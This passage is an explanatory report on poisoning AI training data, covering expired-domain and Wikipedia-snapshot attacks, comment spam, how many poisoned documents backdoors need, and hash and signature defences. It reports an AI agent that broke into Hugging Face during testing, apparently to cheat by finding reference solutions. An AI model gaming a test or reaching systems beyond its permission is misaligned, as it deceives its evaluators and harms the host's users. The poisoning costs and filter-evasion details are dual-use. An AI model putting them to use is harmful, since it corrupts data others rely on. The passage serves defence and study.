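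| Dataset host | The publisher's account holders, the host's staff, anyone with a stolen credential | Arbitrary changes to the hosted copy | Who can replace a published file, and does the host keep old versions? |
| Cleaning and selection | Authors of the code and its rules, and the maintainers of software packages it uses | Arbitrary changes, including deletion | Who can approve a change to the code? |
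| Labelling | Annotators, contractors, their supervisors, operators of automatic labelling tools | Limited changes, mostly to labels | How many people decide each label? |
| Quality checks | People who set the pass criteria or report the results | Influence | Can the same person supply data and approve it? |
| Storage | Staff and programs with write permission, and administrators who can grant it | Arbitrary changes | Who had permission at any time since the data arrived? |
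| Copy used for training | Any account or program that can write to the fast local copy | Arbitrary changes to that copy | Does training need anything beyond permission to read? |

Some of these entries don't need write access. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that training typically only needs to read the dataset. Training programs often flip or crop images, but they can do that to temporary copies. Quality checks don't need write access either, although whoever controls the pass criteria can still let bad records through. Removing unnecessary write access takes little work compared with searching the data for malicious edits afterwards.

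Other entries are hard to fill in. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, observe that collecting and labelling enough data is too expensive for most organisations, which therefore rely on public or commercial datasets. That exposes them to insiders and to attacks on their suppliers. A buyer may never learn who labelled the data or who had access to the seller's storage. In that case, the developer should enter "unknown" and treat that step as open to an attacker.

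No one can name every person able to change a dataset taken from the web. LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million links to images with captions, draws on 5.6 million domains. A developer can only describe these people as a group and ask how easily an outsider could join it.

### Links whose content changes

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how easily an attacker with little money or skill, and no inside help, could get altered material into a large dataset. Much earlier research had assumed that an attacker could alter some training data and then studied the damage.

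One weakness comes from how publishers distribute large image collections. LAION-5B has five billion images, which would take up several hundred terabytes, and republishing other people's pictures raises privacy and copyright problems. Its publishers therefore released a list of web addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who trains on such a dataset downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years later.

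When a publisher distributes a dataset as a list of links to pictures, the pictures can change even though the list stays the same. A website owner can replace a picture at any time. Somebody else can also register the domain name if the owner stops renewing it. Old links then lead to the new owner's server, which can return any picture the new owner chooses. Even if the publisher checked the original pictures carefully, later users may download different ones. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

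The new owner can't change the captions, which are in the publisher's list, but they can read the list to see which captions belong to the pictures they now control. In the older face datasets that the researchers examined, the text they can't change is the name of the person in the photograph.

To see how much material was exposed, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable only if a registrar also offered it for sale. They excluded domains held by resellers because those tend to be expensive and slow to buy. They then calculated how many images a buyer could control by spending 1,000 US dollars on the domains with the most images per dollar.

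Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone who bought expired domains could control between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. Their table of results, which a later revision extended from ten datasets to thirteen, gives somewhat different figures, from at least 0.01 per cent to at least 0.61 per cent. At domain prices from July 2023, 60 dollars a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of any of the original ten. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images.

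Older datasets were more exposed. When the researchers measured them, 6.48 per cent of the images in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, were on expired domains, compared with 0.71 per cent for LAION-400M, from 2021. But even COYO-700M, which the researchers checked on the day of its release, 30 August 2022, was exposed. For less than 1,000 dollars, anyone could have bought expired domains that hosted 0.1 per cent of its images. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the earliest domains to lapse.

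The exposure matters mainly if people are still downloading these datasets. To find out, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests to them, beginning in August 2022. They returned an error for every image, so they didn't alter anyone's data.

The researchers' six domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other automatic visitors. The researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of its requests to the domains also had to be for images in that dataset. For CC-3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, these rules reduced the count from 2,401 internet addresses a month to 64.

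They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their position could have altered. Their paper is inconsistent about the period, giving twelve months for the recording and six for this count. Either way, people were still downloading every dataset for which they report a figure, at rates from about two to at least 29 complete downloads a month. Their method assumes that each user downloads from a single internet address, so it misses people who spread a download over several.

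The count also excludes people who download only part of a large collection. The researchers found that users rarely download the billion-image datasets whole, because those are mostly used to build smaller ones. A developer who uses a smaller collection drawn from LAION may therefore depend on the same expired domains without having chosen LAION.

These figures describe 2022 and 2023. Since then, some domains will have been bought and others will have expired, and several publishers have added hashes that let a downloader detect a changed file. The paper's revised table includes three collections published after the paper first appeared, and a buyer with 1,000 dollars could still control at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each.

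### Edits that outlive their correction

An outsider can change the content of a public site without owning its domain. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles or comment on many other pages. Wikipedia editors usually remove vandalism quickly, often within minutes, which might keep most of it out of training sets.

Developers, however, usually train on snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live pages but publishes snapshots of the whole site, which for the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a bad edit is on a page when the snapshot reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot even after an editor corrects the article. Because the schedule is regular and public, an attacker can time an edit without relying entirely on chance. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

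They estimated the exposure without touching Wikipedia. They took the public record of edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified corrections by the phrases that editors typically leave when they undo a change. They then combined the time that corrections took with an estimate of when each snapshot had reached each article. In simplified form, the share of malicious edits that would get into a snapshot is the average, over all articles, of

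(1 − r) × b.

Here r is the probability that somebody reverts the edit before the snapshot reaches the article, and b is 1 if the edit comes before the snapshot and 0 otherwise. The researchers knew the snapshot times only approximately, so they used whichever end of the possible range was worse for the attacker, counting any edit that might have been late as late.

For English Wikipedia, the result was 6.5 per cent, meaning that if someone tried to alter every article once, at least about one attempt in fifteen would end up in the snapshot. The figure doesn't measure how much of a snapshot is false. Carlini and colleagues say that blocks on internet addresses and limits on editing speed would probably keep a real attacker well below this share. They also chose the most favourable timing after seeing the data, which a real attacker couldn't do exactly.

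Other assumptions make the figure too low. An attacker targeting a few articles could try more than once, but the estimate allows for only one attempt. When an editor undid a change, the researchers assumed the edit just before it was the vandalism. If the vandalism was older, it had survived longer than they recorded. For contamination aimed at a chosen subject, the chance of success on a handful of articles matters more than the share of the whole encyclopedia, and the estimate is less informative about that chance.

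The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages, and the results ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. In 22 of those languages, the estimate was higher than for English Wikipedia. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing more regular. These figures are less precise than the English one because the phrases that mark a correction are harder to identify across so many languages. The researchers consider shares this large unlikely in practice.

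Malicious Wikipedia edits also matter more in languages other than English because there is less other text to dilute them. English Wikipedia made up only 1.5 per cent of The Pile, the dataset that Alber and colleagues altered in their medical study. But Google's multilingual BERT, an early language model, trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

The researchers told Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, about the weakness before publishing, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. Giving editors time to review recent changes before taking a snapshot would reduce the risk.

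### Annotators, suppliers and staff

Carlini and colleagues assumed that everyone who publishes, collects or downloads the data is honest, so their numbers leave out most of the lower half of the table.

Annotators can usually change only the labels on the examples they receive, and assigning those examples at random stops them from choosing targets in advance. Even so, they can easily hide a few deliberate errors among honest ones. Suppose each annotator labels 50,000 photographs and an honest one gets 2 per cent wrong, or 1,000. If one annotator adds 100 deliberate errors, a supervisor who rechecks 500 of that person's labels should expect to find 11 mistakes instead of 10, a difference too small to prompt an investigation.

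If three people label each photograph independently and the majority decides, one dishonest annotator can't settle any label alone. But majority voting doesn't protect against a manager at the labelling contractor who can edit the results before delivery. The table should therefore name the contractor's staff with access to the finished file, as well as the annotators.

Software suppliers can have the same access to a dataset as the developer's own engineers. Smith and Ingram describe an attack from late 2022 on users of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building models. Someone uploaded a malicious package to a public software library under the same name as a component of PyTorch's test version, and the standard installer installed the public copy instead. The package collected user names, system settings and files from the machines that installed it.

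That package stole data and isn't known to have changed any. But code that a developer installs generally runs with the developer's permissions, so a similar package could edit any dataset the developer can edit. System settings on developers' machines also often include storage passwords.

A company that hosts datasets may be able to change thousands of them. Hugging Face hosts datasets and models that people publish, along with small applications called Spaces. Gülen (2024) reported in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* that the company had detected unauthorised access to Spaces secrets, the credentials those applications use. Anyone who steals a credential with write permission can change files under the owner's name. Gülen doesn't describe any altered datasets.

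### Known incidents and campaigns

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already exploited expired domains. They searched for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and now served different pictures. For CC-3M, they had the original images to compare with, and they examined every domain that hosted more than ten of them. One domain fitted the pattern. A reseller had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image request.

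LAION-400M was harder to search because innocent changes to its images are so common. The researchers had kept only numerical summaries of the original pictures, and by August 2022, 183 million images, almost half of the collection, no longer matched their summaries. The researchers checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found no evidence of an attack. They could still have missed a careful attacker who changed a few hundred pictures on one small domain. The whole search covered two datasets and, for LAION-400M, ended in August 2022.

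Since then, the best-known suspected attempt to feed false material to AI systems has involved the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time when asked about them.

That figure does not show that the models had learned the claims in training. Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer, and some of those in NewsGuard's audit cited the network's articles, which suggests they found them by searching. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested chatbots later in 2025 for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. About 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and about 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. The researchers attributed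 this mainly to chatbots finding few reliable sources on some subjects. The two groups asked different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, and neither examined any company's training data.

Other people have campaigned openly to spoil training data. In January 2026 *The Register*, a technology news site, reported on Poison Fountain, a project whose anonymous organisers ask website owners to link to pages of faulty code so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect it for training. Site owners who take part have the right to edit their own sites, just as artists have the right to alter their own pictures with Nightshade. Companies rarely publish what they collect or discard, so outsiders can't tell how much of this code models have been trained on.

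The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face is the clearest recent case of an intruder inside a dataset host. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it began with a malicious dataset. Uploading a dataset should give its owner control over only that dataset, but this one exploited two flaws to run code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend.

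An AI agent broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing its ability to exploit software flaws. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on the test by finding its reference solutions. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intrusion included access to five datasets and affected no other customer-facing datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026) gives a technical timeline.

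In its July 16 statement, Hugging Face described its software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) as "verified clean", but for public models, datasets and Spaces it reported "no evidence of tampering". The company didn't say in the statement whether anyone had compared the hosted datasets with copies from before the intrusion. It did analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which could have revealed changes to a dataset if the log was complete.

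Dubach makes a similar point about the incident's other findings in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, arguing that the absence of unauthorised packages does not mean the intruder had no write access. The apparent motive is somewhat reassuring, because an agent looking for answers has little reason to alter other people's data, but the company inferred that motive from what the agent did. Developers who downloaded a hosted dataset before July 2026 can compare that copy with the current one, but those without an older copy depend on Hugging Face's own investigation.

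## How many altered examples are enough

Write access only helps an attacker if enough altered examples reach the training data to change what the model learns. Call n the number of altered examples that must be there, and p the probability that any one attempted edit gets that far. The attacker should expect to need about

n / p

attempts. For an expired domain or a well-timed Wikipedia edit, p can be high. On an ordinary web page it is much lower, because developers discard most of what their crawlers collect.

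### From a web comment to the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated p for comments under web pages, which a program can post in great numbers. Their analysis, which they call HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

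A scan of 181,857 web pages detected comment systems on 3.4 per cent of them. The pages came from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in open training datasets.

During text extraction, a program strips out menus and layout and keeps the plain text. To avoid posting anything on real sites, the researchers replaced existing comments in the saved pages with invented question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The extraction program kept 71.9 per cent of the pairs.

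They then ran the extracted pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open collection for training language models. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8 per cent of the pages. An English-language filter kept 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 per cent of what remained, leaving 5.5 per cent of the extracted pages. The filters work on whole pages, so a comment is kept or removed along with the article above it.

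The product 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 is about 0.13 per cent. Graf and colleagues write 0.15 per cent in their introduction, but their measurements give 0.13. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 altered pages in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages.

The researchers point out that 0.13 per cent is more than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of the documents in Dolma 3. That comparison holds only if the attacker tries every page in Common Crawl. The estimate also uses pages from a past crawl, so it leaves out the chance that the next crawler won't revisit a page after the attacker comments on it.

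For some channels, such as advertisements, p is close to zero. The same researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on saved pages and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. Even when a browser ran the code, they found no text written by an advertiser.

### Using the estimate for defence

Because the probabilities multiply, a developer who cuts any one of them to a tenth forces the attacker to try ten times as many pages, 1.9 million instead of 190,000. Cutting two of them to a tenth each raises the number to 19 million. An extraction program that removed nine comments in ten, honest ones included, would cut one probability to a tenth without having to recognise any malicious comments.

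Website owners can also lower the probabilities by requiring an account to comment. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent, let visitors post without one. If an attacker could use only those pages, the share of usable pages would fall from 3.4 to about 0.8 per cent, and the attacker would need about 820,000 attempts for 250 successes.

Some of these cuts add much less work for the attacker than others. A program can quickly detect and skip pages without a comment form, so those pages take almost no effort. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the training data is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 per cent, so 250 successes take about 6,300 posted comments. If comment forms were rarer, the attacker would have to search more pages but not post more comments, whereas stricter extraction or filtering would require more of both.

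The survival rate of 5.5 per cent probably understates how many planted comments a careful attacker could get through the filters. Survival seems to depend mainly on the page, since pages with their natural comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2 per cent, and repeatedly rewriting the planted comments with a language model didn't significantly improve their survival. An attacker could therefore do much better by choosing suitable pages than by posting at random. For example, posting only on English pages would avoid much of the loss at the language filter. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that developers make this selection easier when they publish their data sources and filters.

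Other errors make the estimate too high. The researchers identified comment systems from the pages' code, which doesn't show spam protection running on the server. They also didn't model moderators who delete comments, and they tested only one set of filters.

The content of the edit also matters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this to pages with planted comments, random characters survived in only 1.2 per cent of the pages and a trigger phrase for a backdoor in 6.7 per cent, but claims that a company or product was better than its rival survived in 65.3 per cent. Rewriting therefore protects much better against odd strings of characters than against ordinary-looking opinions, so a developer needs a separate value of p for each.

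### The number that a backdoor needs

The figure of 250 altered documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies of pretraining had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would need to alter more documents, and the largest models would be the hardest to attack.

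To test this, the researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule for matching the amount of data to the size of a model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. In every setting they scattered 100, 250 or 500 altered documents at random through the data, and they ran each combination three times with different random starting points.

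Each altered document contained up to 1,000 characters of real text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it succeeded at every model size and had raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

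An altered document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The 13-billion-weight model read 260 billion tokens, which makes the altered share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent.

Altered documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens. That share was about 22 times as large as the largest model's. If the share had determined the outcome, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 altered documents to match the smallest.

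Larger models can also learn from fewer examples, so greater sensitivity might have cancelled out the dilution. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 250 documents still worked in extra runs with the smaller models, where the researchers changed the amount of clean text but kept the model's size fixed.

The researchers tried only three counts, so the threshold for this behaviour lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and even 249 could be enough. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and they did not settle whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. Assuming that the count stays constant for models with more than 13 billion weights is an extrapolation.

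Graf and colleagues combine this count with the estimate for web comments, which requires a further assumption. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain roughly 3 per cent as much text as the 250 documents did. The comments in the HALFLIFE test were also fluent English, and random tokens would probably pass the quality filter less often. The 190,000 pages are best read as a rough lower estimate for an attacker who posts at random.

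### Order, density and later training

Pretraining a new model for every question would take a lot of compute, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published copies from many stages of training. They resumed training from those copies and added text that switched from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the share of altered examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the attack's success again depended on how many altered examples the model had been trained on.

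The density of altered examples within each batch made a small difference. A model trains on examples in batches and updates its weights after each batch. When half of a batch consisted of altered examples, the attack needed more of them in total than when a tenth did. The researchers suspect that the model has to go through a certain number of updates that include altered text, so crowding the examples into a few batches wastes some of them. Edits to scattered web pages avoid that waste because they end up spread across many batches.

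One experiment tested timing by feeding the model batches made up entirely of altered text after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches, keeping the size of the weight updates the same each time. Four such batches were enough at all three points, so long clean training beforehand gave the model no protection.

Clean training afterwards weakened the backdoor, but slowly. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean data as the one before. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the altered batches, the model sometimes switched to German at phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped doing this as clean training continued. A backdoor from early in pretraining may therefore be weaker but also harder to find by accident.

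Fine-tuning takes fewer altered examples. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo the switch to German, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 altered examples. They got a similar pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number of altered examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. If the two are proportional, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the required number by only about a quarter. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit almost as well.

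The developer's settings had more influence than the amount of clean data. Making the weight updates sixteen times smaller raised the number of altered examples needed to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo from 20 to 90. In Llama, the backdoor almost vanished when all the altered examples came first and 100,000 clean ones followed. Putting the altered examples at the very end worked well if there were at least 100, but not if the updates shrank towards the end of training, as they often do. Spreading the altered examples evenly through training worked best for the attacker, and developers do this when they shuffle the data.

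Training directly against the unwanted behaviour helped most. The researchers further trained two backdoored copies of GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples pushed the backdoor's success rate below 30 per cent, and the same treatment brought Pythia's close to zero. But the researchers knew what the backdoor did and chose examples to oppose it, which a developer who suspects nothing can't do. They also note that in 2024 Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors in larger models could survive safety training, although those backdoors came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

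### Wrong pictures, false facts and slanted opinions

In image datasets, a few edits can be enough to cause a targeted error. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and left the captions unchanged. The original pictures were hosted on domains that anyone could have bought for a total of $1,000. They then trained a model that matches pictures with captions and can classify a picture by picking the class name that fits it best.

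Two versions of the attack each replaced 0.00025 per cent of the pictures in the collection. The first was meant to make the model put a particular image in a wrong class, and it succeeded 60 per cent of the time. The second was meant to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag a particular image as sexual or otherwise unsafe, and it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

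Earlier attacks on such models often needed 0.01 per cent of the training pictures. That was about 300 of the 3 million used in that work, and the attacker could rewrite the captions too. The later attack used only about three times as many pictures in a collection more than a hundred times as large, and the attacker had less control. The two attacks differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything about counts, but it fits what Souly and colleagues found. For a developer, the worrying part is that 60 dollars' worth of expired domains held about forty times as many LAION-400M pictures as the later attack used.

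In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues found that medical falsehoods did harm when they made up 0.001 per cent of the training data. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that share would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. That is about six times as much altered text as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. A developer can't tell from the percentage alone whether a larger dataset would have diluted the falsehoods or whether the same number of documents would have done the same harm.

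Graf and colleagues tested a milder kind of influence by trying to make models prefer Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they mixed 40 short exchanges favouring one side into the pretraining data, repeating them until they made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. Then they took 20 new statements, swapped the two names in each, and checked which version the model gave the higher probability.

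A clean model with 1.3 billion weights favoured the attacker's side in 52.5 per cent of the comparisons, close to chance. Pretraining with 0.1 per cent altered text shifted the figure by 19 points, to 71.5 per cent. Even 0.001 per cent altered text shifted it by 11 points.

The researchers then gave the models ordinary instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuning data contained nothing about the companies, yet the 19-point shift shrank to under 3. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. Larger models may therefore lose such shifts more easily, but the largest one tested had only 1.3 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and the finding conflicts with what Hubinger and colleagues saw with backdoors. Backdoors also differ from a faint leaning because ordinary fine-tuning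 data may never include the trigger.

The researchers set the number of altered tokens as a share of the training data, and each model was trained on about 40 tokens per weight. At the same share, larger models were therefore trained on more altered tokens. Some pairs of runs had about the same number of altered tokens but a tenfold difference in share.

| Altered tokens | Model size (weights) | Altered share | Shift before instruction tuning |
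|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 points |
| 6 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 points |

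The shifts are within two points of each other in three of the four pairs (all but the pair at 520,000 and 600,000 tokens), so the count predicts the result much better than the share does. Model size changes along with the share in every pair, so the table can't separate the effect of dilution from the larger models' greater ability to learn from rare examples.

### When the count matters and when the proportion does

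The spam filter helps explain how a constant number of altered examples can be enough. In that example, 40 insertions made "lantern" 5-to-1 evidence of legitimate mail. If the collection were ten times as large, so that 100 messages of each kind already contained the word, the same 40 insertions would give 140 against 100, or 1.4 to 1, and the attack would mostly fail.

Suppose the attacker uses an invented word that no unaltered message contains. Forty messages labeled legitimate contain it and no spam does, whatever the size of the collection. Spam filters usually add one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, so in both the small collection and the large one, the word is 41-to-1 evidence that a message is legitimate. Clean data dilute an edit only if they contain the feature the edit relies on.

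A rare trigger is like the invented word, so the number of altered examples should determine whether the model learns it. A false claim about a common subject is more like "lantern". It competes with honest text, so its effect depends on its share of the text about that subject. The brand experiment fits this pattern less well, because the web has plenty of text about Boeing and Airbus. Perhaps direct comparisons of the two are rare enough that 40 repeated exchanges met little competition.

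Later work on backdoors mostly supports the view that the number of altered examples matters more than their share of the data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights 161 times, varying the numbers of altered and clean examples separately. Their backdoor made a software agent add a hidden, harmful command to its work once the date reached a certain year. It never took hold with fewer than 750 altered examples, even when those made up 49 per cent of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. That threshold is at least eight times the one for switching GPT-3.5-turbo to German, so the number needed depends heavily on the behaviour, the model and the training settings. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the work by Souly and colleagues, so this is a weaker test of whether clean data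 dilutes the effect.

The ratio of altered to clean examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When altered examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2 per cent of ordinary requests. When they did, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. An attacker who supplies most of a dataset therefore risks exposure in ordinary testing.

Clarke and colleagues found that the number of altered examples and their share of the training set can both matter. In their experiment with number lists and the name Michael, they varied the altered share of a 30,000-example training set. The model answered in German most often, 58.7 per cent of the time, when the share was 30 per cent, and never when it was zero or 100 per cent. But a favourable mixture couldn't make up for too few altered examples. For Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model, cutting the old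 bird names from 600 to 100 while keeping the total the same reduced the share of replies that sounded like the 19th century from 77.3 to 7.7 per cent.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reported a directly contrary result. When fine-tuning data gave a model a broad liking for a subject, the strength of the effect depended on the percentage of examples altered, not the number.

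For an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse, the proportion is the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with a known share ε of corrupted tokens and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose compared with a clean model. They write the relative rise as Δ and found that it roughly follows

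Δ ≈ C · ε^a,

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. A simple argument predicts that a should be 2. A small share of corrupted data moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. Training on clean data has already brought the loss to its lowest point, where the curve is flat, so a small move raises the loss only in proportion to its square. Cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth.

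The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. The researchers attribute this to data in which a few rare examples contain much of the information, so limiting the corruption's influence also discards some of what the model should learn. Because a and C change, nobody can yet use the formula to determine a safe share for a new model. The researchers also measured only general quality, not how well any backdoor worked.

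The two measures can give opposite results for the same dataset. Souly and colleagues ran their backdoored Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks, and its accuracy differed from the clean model's by at most one percentage point. A developer could correctly conclude that corrupting 0.00016 per cent of the training text had little effect on the model's general performance and still miss a working backdoor.

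Near the threshold, chance also affects whether a backdoor works. In one setting that Pallakonda and colleagues tried, four runs used the same data mixture and differed only in their random starting conditions. Their training losses ended within 0.007 of one another, yet the backdoor worked 23 per cent of the time in one run and 99.7 per cent in another. A developer who trains a single trial model on a doubtful batch and sees nothing wrong may just have been lucky, so the trial is worth repeating several times.

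## Checking that the data have not changed

A trial model can miss a bad batch by luck. Comparing files is a narrower check, but it can show almost with certainty whether the files about to be used for training are bit-for-bit identical to those that arrived on an earlier day. If they are, the developer can rule out edits by anyone who gained write access after that day. The check also doesn't require knowing what a harmful edit looks like.

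### Fingerprints for files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, its hash. SHA-256, which most of the tools below use, gives a 32-byte hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel of a photograph or one comma in a text gives a hash that looks unrelated to the original.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on a system for checking data as they load for training, names two properties that make hashes useful against an attacker. It must be hard to find a file that produces a given hash, and hard to find any two files that share one. The second property, collision resistance, matters whenever an outsider supplies the data. Without it, a contributor could make two photographs with the same hash, one harmless and one altered, submit the harmless one, wait for the developer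 to inspect and hash it, then swap in the other. Every later hash check would pass. Researchers have known since 2004 how to make such pairs for MD5, an older hash function, but nobody has published one for SHA-256.

### One hash for a million files

Suppose a dataset has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) files. The developer hashes each file and lists the hashes beside the file names. The hashes take up about 34 megabytes. Hashing the list gives a single 32-byte value that identifies the whole dataset, because changing any file changes its line in the list and therefore the list's hash. But checking one file against that value requires the entire list.

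A hash tree, or Merkle tree, removes that need. The developer pairs the file hashes, joins each pair end to end and hashes the result, which leaves 524,288 hashes. A second round leaves 262,144, and after 20 rounds in total only one hash remains, called the root. The root is also 32 bytes long, and changing any file would change it.

To show that one file belongs to the dataset, whoever holds the tree supplies 20 hashes. The first is the file's partner in the first round, the next is the partner of the resulting hash in the second round, and so on up the tree. Write H for the hash function, s₁ to s₂₀ for the supplied hashes and ‖ for joining two values end to end. The person checking the file computes

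r₀ = H(file), r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ s₁), r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ s₂), …, r₂₀ = H(r₁₉ ‖ s₂₀)

and accepts the file if r₂₀ equals the root. (The file's position in the dataset determines which half of each pair goes first.) The 20 hashes come to 640 bytes, and it doesn't matter whether the person who sends them is honest. To get an altered file past the check, they would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path.

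For a million files the tree saves little, since any laptop can hold a 34-megabyte list, but the saving grows with the dataset. Hashes for the five billion pictures of LAION-5B would take 160 gigabytes, but a proof for one picture would need only 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte. Gan and Ghodsi point out that a tree also takes little computation to update, because a change to one file affects only the hashes between that file and the root.

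They also describe lattice hashing, which adds the file hashes together instead of nesting them. For two sets of files A and B that don't overlap,

LtHash(A ∪ B) = LtHash(A) + LtHash(B),

so a developer who adds a batch of data can add its hash to the old total, and can subtract it again if the batch turns out to be bad. Addition gives the same total in any order, so each file's position has to go into its hash first. The method has no equivalent of the 20-hash proof.

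With any of these methods, each hash should cover the file's name and label as well as its contents. In many image datasets the folder name is the label, so moving a photograph from the "stop" folder to the "speed limit 50" folder relabels it without changing the file's contents.

### Signing the list

An intruder who can rewrite both the files and the stored root can compute a new root that matches the altered files. A digital signature guards against this. The developer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. A signing program uses the private key to sign the root, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that root. Signing the 32-byte root is enough to cover the whole dataset.

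The person checking a signature needs to know whose to expect, or an intruder's own valid signature would pass. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, ties signatures to people so that users don't have to work out who owns which key. According to Gan and Ghodsi, it confirms the signer's identity through OpenID Connect, the login standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, and records identities and signatures in a log that anyone checking can consult.

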